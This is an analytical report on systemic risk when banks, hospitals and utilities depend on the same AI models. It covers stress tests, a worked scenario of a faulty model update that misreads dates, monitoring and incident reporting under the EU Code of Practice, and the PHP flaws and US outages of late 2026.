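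Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that an industry group then simulated disruption at a global cloud provider in October. In December the authorities planned to rehearse how they would coordinate during simultaneous incidents involving the most advanced AI. The Bank's 2027 operational stress test will include a similar scenario and examine how firms and the wider sector restore their services. The article gives no results for the October simulation, so the exercise isn't yet evidence that British finance could cope with such a disruption.

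The Bank's second system-wide exercise covers private markets, where investors lend to companies or buy stakes in them outside public exchanges. According to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, share prices fall by 35% in the scenario, inflation reaches 7% and the British economy shrinks by 4%. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) adds that the scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies. Such a fall could hurt banks that use no AI, so the exercise reveals little about reliance on a model. Officials were considering AI as the subject of the next system-wide exercise.

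A cross-sector test should include at least one scenario without an attacker. Most of 2026's major cloud outages came from software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Microsoft's November outage affected police departments and schools as well as OpenAI. The emphasis on attackers is still understandable, because Britain's cyber agency counted more than 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 the year before, as Liz Oakes noted in a speech published by the Bank.

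### A faulty update that goes unnoticed for three days

The following scenario for the invented country needs only an ordinary mistake. All its figures are invented.

At 6 a.m. on Monday 1 February, the developer releases a new version of its model that sometimes swaps the day and the month, so that 03/04 becomes 4 March instead of 3 April. Dates after the 12th are unaffected because there is no thirteenth month. The vendor checks the update with appointments on the 20th and finds nothing wrong.

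On Monday the bank's assistant reads payments dated 1 February as a month old and marks many of them as suspicious, and staff block them. On Tuesday the problem disappears, because 02/02 is the same date whether the day or the month comes first, and the bank assumes the problem is solved. Meanwhile, the electricity operator's assistant moves a repair from 8 February to 2 August. The hospital sends 1,200 letters in three days. Sixty of the drafts contain a wrong date, and staff correct half of them.

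On Thursday morning, a patient phones to ask why her letter gives a different date from the one her doctor mentioned. By noon, all three organisations have switched off the assistant. Some patients with appointments on Friday 5 February think their appointments are on 2 May.

| Participant | What it must answer |
|---|---|
| Developer | Which customers have the new version? Is the old one still available, and how soon could it be running again? Whom do we warn before we know the cause? |
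| Cloud host | Do we have enough capacity to run the old version for everyone at once? |
| Vendor | Did anyone tell us about the update? Which customers do we help first? |
| Bank | Which blocked payments were legitimate? Which of them were for wages, medicines or repairs? |
| Hospital | Which letters are wrong? Who phones Friday's patients, and how long can we write letters by hand? |
| Electricity operator | Which repairs have moved? Did engineers approve any switching instruction with a wrong date? |
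| The three agencies | How would we learn that the other sectors have the same problem? Who decides the order of recovery? |

The hospital will probably first answer that it would check every letter, because 30 wrong letters reached patients and it doesn't know which ones. At five minutes each, checking 1,200 letters takes 100 hours. In that time, the same staff could have written 400 letters by hand at 15 minutes each, and 400 is the largest backlog the hospital can tolerate. Checking every letter is sensible, but it could push the backlog to that limit. The hospital could avoid most of this work if it had the program that compares letters with the booking system ready.

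The second round combines the answers. The agency that supplies temporary clerks might be among the businesses whose payments the bank has blocked, and might refuse to send anyone until it is paid. The bank could prevent this by releasing certain payments first, but only if somebody tells it which ones the hospital needs.

The organisers can find the point of failure by lengthening the period before discovery. Each extra day adds 400 letters and about 33 hours of checking. They should also run the scenario twice, once with the old version available within two hours and once with it gone. If only the second run leads to disaster, a contract that requires the developer to keep old versions may be worth more than any other precaution.

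A discussion can't show whether staff would take three days to notice the wrong dates, because the organisers set that delay in advance. Planting wrong dates in practice letters would test this better.

### Exercises by governments and AI companies

In a tabletop exercise, people play their own role or somebody else's and respond to events as the organisers reveal them, usually under time pressure. This works well for finding out who would phone whom and who has the authority to decide, but not for measuring a backlog. The exercise that British financial authorities planned for December is about this kind of coordination.

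*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, Axios, 9 October 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also preparing for the public and political reaction to a catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios and said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

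These scenarios cross sectors, but the planning Curi describes focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and executives hope to influence the laws that would follow. That may protect a company after a disaster, but it would not restore electricity. OpenAI's exercises may well cover technical responses too, although its brief statement includes no details. Many industry insiders told Axios they expect a major event within six to twelve months. Such predictions are weak evidence about timing, but companies that take them seriously have good reason to include hospitals, banks and utilities in their exercises.

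### What can go wrong with an exercise

An exercise covers only what its designers imagined, and participants may prepare for that scenario instead of fixing the underlying weakness. The hospital might write a program to handle swapped dates and still be unprepared if the next update left out allergies. Organisers can reduce this problem by changing the fault each time, while keeping the service and its limit the same, and by withholding the details until the day of the exercise.

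Important participants may be missing. The Bank of England doesn't regulate asset managers, so the 17 in its current exercise, including Apollo and KKR, are taking part voluntarily. In the invented country, no agency can compel the developer, the cloud host or the vendor to attend. If the developer stays away, someone has to guess whether the old version still exists, and the result may depend on that guess. The hospital and the bank could write attendance into their contracts with the vendor, which could ask the same of the developer. Financial regulators that oversee critical suppliers directly already have stronger powers.

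Secrecy is harder to resolve. Participants won't admit weaknesses that attackers or competitors could read about, but a hospital can't learn from a bank's exercise if the bank keeps everything confidential. The Bank of England's 2024 report reaches a reasonable compromise by naming the participants but publishing findings by type of firm. In a country with one bank and one hospital, such findings would identify the organisation, so the agencies would have to share them privately.

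Finally, failing an exercise often has no consequences. The Bank didn't use its exercise to test individual firms, which probably made their answers more candid but also meant that no firm could fail. An exercise can still support changes. The Bank's report pointed to a new facility for lending to non-banks in a crisis, which was already in preparation and opened two months later. For essential services, participants should agree beforehand that each weakness will get a named owner and a deadline, and organisers should repeat the scenario after the deadline. The hospital would then have to show that it had reserved its three clerks, or that it no longer needed them.

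## Monitoring deployed AI and revising the assessment

The hospital could pass its exercise in March and fail the same one in September. By then the vendor may have changed the model, nurses may have found new uses for the assistant, and the staff who could write letters by hand may have left. Someone has to watch for these changes, and it helps to decide in advance which ones call for a new assessment.

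### What to watch and who can see it

| What to watch | Who holds the data | What should trigger a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns of use | The vendor and developer, from logs, and managers who know what staff do with the answers | Staff use the product for a task nobody assessed, or it starts to act without approval |
| Near misses (errors that someone catches before they do harm) | The staff who catch them, if they write them down | An unfamiliar kind of error, or a sudden change in the number of familiar ones |
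| Incidents | The organisation, its regulator and sometimes the developer | Any serious harm, or the same fault at a second organisation |
| Growth in dependence | The organisation, from staffing records and drills | Staff could work without the product for less time than it takes to replace it |
| Failures that coincide across sectors | Each agency has a part, and usually nobody has the whole | Two sectors that share a supplier have unexplained failures in the same week |

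The hospital already meets the trigger for dependence, because its staff can write letters by hand for only four days, while switching models takes three weeks.

Counts of near misses are easy to misread. In the earlier example of 400 letters a day, staff caught about 7.6 errors a day with the old model and 3.2 with the new one. A manager who counted only these near misses would have thought the letters were getting safer, even though the number of faulty letters reaching patients had doubled.

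A second, separate check gives a better estimate of the total number of errors. Suppose a clerk finds 30 wrong dates in a batch of letters, and a colleague who checks the same letters finds 40, 20 of which the clerk also found. The clerk found half of the errors her colleague found, so her 30 are probably about half of all the errors, which makes the total about 60. Together they found 50, so they both missed about ten. If they tend to notice the same obvious mistakes, the true number is higher.

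People also have to be willing to report their mistakes. NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for American pilots and air traffic controllers, separately from the regulator that can take away their licences. A hospital could similarly let nurses report near misses to someone other than their manager.

### Monitoring and reporting under the EU Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the Code of Practice covers models with "systemic risk" in the AI Act's narrow legal sense. Under Measure 3.5, developers who sign it must keep gathering information after release about what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. The Code suggests eleven methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, monitoring of public forums and known malware, and analysis of logs that protects users' privacy. Developers must consider these methods but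 needn't use all of them. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, normally including a version with the fewest safety measures.

A developer that offers its own product must monitor the model inside it. When other companies build products on its model, the developer depends more on what those companies report. In the invented country, the developer might see a million requests from the vendor without knowing which came from the hospital.

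Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm to which the model directly or indirectly led:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

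The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The first report describes the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The analysis of root causes and any related pattern of near misses can come later. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The European Commission's text explains that developers need to keep records before anything goes wrong, because the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident.

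In the exercise scenario, the faulty update came out on Monday and the hospital discovered the wrong dates on Thursday. Even if the vendor told the developer at once, the two-day deadline would fall on Saturday, after Friday's patients had missed their appointments. That deadline might not apply, because a postponed repair or a blocked payment is usually reversible. The report would go to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, but Commitment 9 doesn't require the developer to warn the bank.

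The Code is stronger on reassessment. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its risk report if it has good reason to think that its case for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds. Examples include new tools, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model "or a similar model". Including similar models is valuable because rival models often make the same mistakes. If an update is needed because the developer is changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. But a routine release that misreads dates would probably not trigger a reassessment, because nobody would expect it to affect the risks in the report.

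### Public incident databases

Anyone can look for similar failures in public databases. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and its editors group together reports, mostly news articles, of the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find relevant news stories from around the world. If a hospital is about to introduce AI-written letters, its staff could spend an hour searching these databases and might find a kind of failure they hadn't considered.

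The databases are a poor guide to how often failures happen. They favour events that attract publicity and seldom record how many people used a product without trouble. Suppose one product has 40 recorded incidents and 4 million users, and another has 10 incidents and 200,000 users. The second has five times as many incidents per user, although the first looks worse. The number of entries can also rise when nothing has become more dangerous. If there are 1,000 real incidents every year and the share that journalists report rises from 5% to 10%, the number of entries doubles.

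The biggest weakness for work across sectors is that news stories rarely name the model and version behind a product. The misread dates might appear as one local story about hospital letters and another about blocked wages, with nothing to connect them. The sector agencies could fix this in their own records by requiring organisations to name the model, version and supplier in every incident report.

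### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs much of the web, including sites built with WordPress. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that in autumn 2026 researchers using AI helped find serious flaws in PHP. Two of the flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, reports that these two had a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10 and that details of them leaked before the planned announcement.

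PHP released its patches on 21 October. By then someone had published a working attack, and security agencies were telling organisations to patch at once or take their systems offline (Kelly, 2026, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*). Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the security work that followed caused limited outages and service delays.

There had been some attacks. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches, and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several security companies also saw attempts before the patches. Fadilpašić's *PHP releases emergency fixes* (2026) reports that some of the world's biggest websites said hackers had targeted them. Alspach notes that the security company WatchTowr was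 observing attempts on the day of the release but did not establish how many organisations had been compromised. The limited outages and delays came from the security work itself. In that respect, the cascade spread through people's reactions, as organisations interrupted their own services in response to news of a danger rather than a broken component.

They did not necessarily overreact, since the precautions may have prevented much worse damage. Investigators could test this by comparing sites that closed or patched immediately with similar sites that waited. If hackers broke into few of the sites that waited, the precautions probably prevented little damage.

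The episode shows the value of keeping a dependency map. According to InfoQ, operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked. Suppliers were checking too. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) lists notices from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Red Hat, among others. A hospital with an up-to-date map could have skipped most of the search.

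An alert about a shared component should therefore trigger a new assessment before anyone is harmed. In the invented country, the three agencies could use the time to agree on an order for patching, so that the hospital and the electricity operator didn't restart important systems on the same night.

### The outages of November 2026

Less than a month later, several large American organisations had outages within a week:

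| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in servers that connect users to their email |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A new router that overwhelmed its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance |

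Grantham-Philips and colleagues also count problems at United Airlines and Marriott. Officials disagreed about what had happened. ABC News' *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero" information that the outages were related or that a malign actor had caused them. In *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, Edwards (2026) quotes Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggesting that AI was changing code faster than older systems could handle. Mullin was repeating what a technology expert had told him, and Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI.

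There are at least three possible explanations for such a cluster, and each needs different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | The second organisation relies on the first, failed after it, and recovered once the first or a replacement was working | The second failed first, or doesn't use the first |
| Common cause | The failed systems share a component or a change, and similar systems without it kept working | The fault exists in only one of them |
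| Coincidence | Investigators confirm a separate cause for each failure, and such failures are common enough to cluster by chance | The same component or change turns up in several investigations |

Failures clearly cascaded within the individual events. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email servers, and North American demand was at its peak. The servers could normally have handled this, but the defect made some of them stop responding. The service then automatically redistributed traffic, which presumably put more load on servers with the same defect. Lacsina's *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage* reports that more than 80% of the affected servers became unresponsive.

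The FAA's failure spread to the airlines. The agency stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, and Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, puts the total at nearly 20,000 cancelled flights. FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the stop as a precaution, so this cascade, too, resulted partly from a human decision. But no published account shows that Microsoft's failure spread to the FAA or the banks. The order of events is weak evidence by itself, because several unrelated failures in the same week would also happen in some order.

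**Common cause.** Microsoft reported that the defect was specific to a configuration used by its email service and was absent from standard Windows, so the same defect is unlikely to have brought down other organisations that use Windows. The FAA blamed one newly installed router and stopped installing others. It also had routers from Texas and Arkansas tested, with help from their manufacturers and the FBI, according to *FAA ground stop* (Kite, 2026). Tests like these are much better evidence than an official's statement on television.

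By contrast, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to patching after the PHP alert, which he said had caused some systems to "not come back up". The banks' outages may have the same cause. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report in which three unnamed people said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that patching was to blame. According to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked failed patches to the NSA and the "banking outages". Both accounts may come from the same briefings, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. JPMorgan's own explanation, a software bug, is consistent with a bad patch but also with many other mistakes. The bank's change records could settle the matter by showing what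 staff had altered just before the failure, whether it was a security fix, and whether undoing it restored the service.

If the patching explanation is right, the organisations were all under pressure to patch but did not necessarily share a faulty component. Each could have broken a different system with a different patch. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October, up from about 170 a year earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that an organisation installs all the fixes and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious outage. The chance of an outage in a given month rises from 1.7% to 13%. If many organisations are in this position, outages will cluster even though investigators find a separate fault behind each one.

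The Straits Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026) and The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) both report officials ruling out a coordinated attack. The outages could still reflect a shared pressure, because hurried patching can cause outages without an attacker. An assessor who asked only whether the outages were an attack would have missed this possibility.

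**Coincidence.** Whether seven outages in a week are surprising depends on how many there usually are. If they happen independently at a steady rate, the chance that at least one week in a year has seven or more is:

| Average number of outages per week | Chance of a week with seven or more during the year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 83% |

Counting any seven consecutive days instead of fixed weeks would raise all three figures. Nobody seems to have published the usual rate for outages of this size. The count of seven outages is also doubtful, because journalists had more reason to report a sign-in problem at Marriott after Microsoft and the FAA had made headlines.

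On the published evidence, Microsoft's and the FAA's failures look like a coincidence, the NSA's was probably a late effect of the PHP alert, and the cause of the banks' problems remains uncertain. Explaining them all the same way would lead to the wrong remedy for some. For example, slower patching wouldn't have prevented the FAA's outage if a new router caused it.

Slower patching is also risky. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that attackers can exploit known flaws while staff are still testing the fixes. He compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He hopes fewer patches will be needed once the underlying problems are fixed, but that may take a while. On 17 November, US cyber authorities were already urging organisations to install a patch for Java, another widely used language,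 after a company used AI to help find a flaw in it.

### When harm spreads in hours

A report due in two days can help other organisations avoid a repeat, but it comes too late to stop harm that spreads in four hours. During the first hours, the people on duty need to know what they may switch off without asking anyone.

They also need a reason to switch it off. Suppose the hospital checks 60 randomly chosen letters each day before posting them, which takes five hours at five minutes per letter. Normally 0.5% of drafts have a wrong date, and the faulty update raises this to 5%.

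| Rule | Chance of noticing the fault on the first day | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if one letter is wrong | 95% | About one day in four |
| Stop if two letters are wrong | 81% | About once a month |

The second rule is probably better, because staff who get a false alarm every few days will soon ignore the alarms. The short program that compares letters with the booking system would be faster still, but it finds only date errors, while a person might notice a missing allergy.

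In the exercise scenario, the bank wrongly blocked payments on Monday. If it had then sent the other organisations a two-line message with the product, the model version and the words "misreads dates", the hospital could have checked its letters that day. Such messages will often be irrelevant, so they should be quick to write and carry no penalty for being wrong.

Automatic responses are faster than any of this, but they can make matters worse, as Microsoft's redistribution of traffic probably did. Releasing each update to a few customers first is safer, but harder with a security patch because the other customers remain exposed while they wait.

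### When harm builds slowly

Monitoring that catches sudden failures can miss gradual harm. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever its error rate is 10% higher than in the previous month. If the rate rises by 3% of its level each month, the hospital never investigates, even though the rate doubles in two years. Comparing each month with a fixed starting point would prompt an investigation in the fourth month. That requires a measurement from the start, ideally from before the hospital used AI, and many organisations never made one.

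Incident reports don't suit such harm either. Under the Code, they should give the start and end dates of an incident, the people affected and the chain of events. A slow decline in doctors' ability to read a patient's full record has no obvious start date or identifiable first victim. The evidence is more likely to come from surveys, health statistics and comparisons between hospitals that adopted AI at different times. This evidence can take years to gather, and a difference between hospitals may have other causes, such as money or staffing.

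A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If one update in ten contained a serious fault, a run of 30 clean updates would still happen about 4% of the time, so two and a half years of monthly updates without trouble would not rule out a fault rate that high.

Growing dependence is easier to measure than most slow harms because an organisation can test it directly. If staff leave or lose practice and can write only 200 letters a day instead of 300, the hospital can manage without the assistant for two days instead of four. The hospital would not see this in its daily work while the assistant was running. Once a year, it could switch the assistant off for a morning, count the letters staff write and update the figure in its dependency map.
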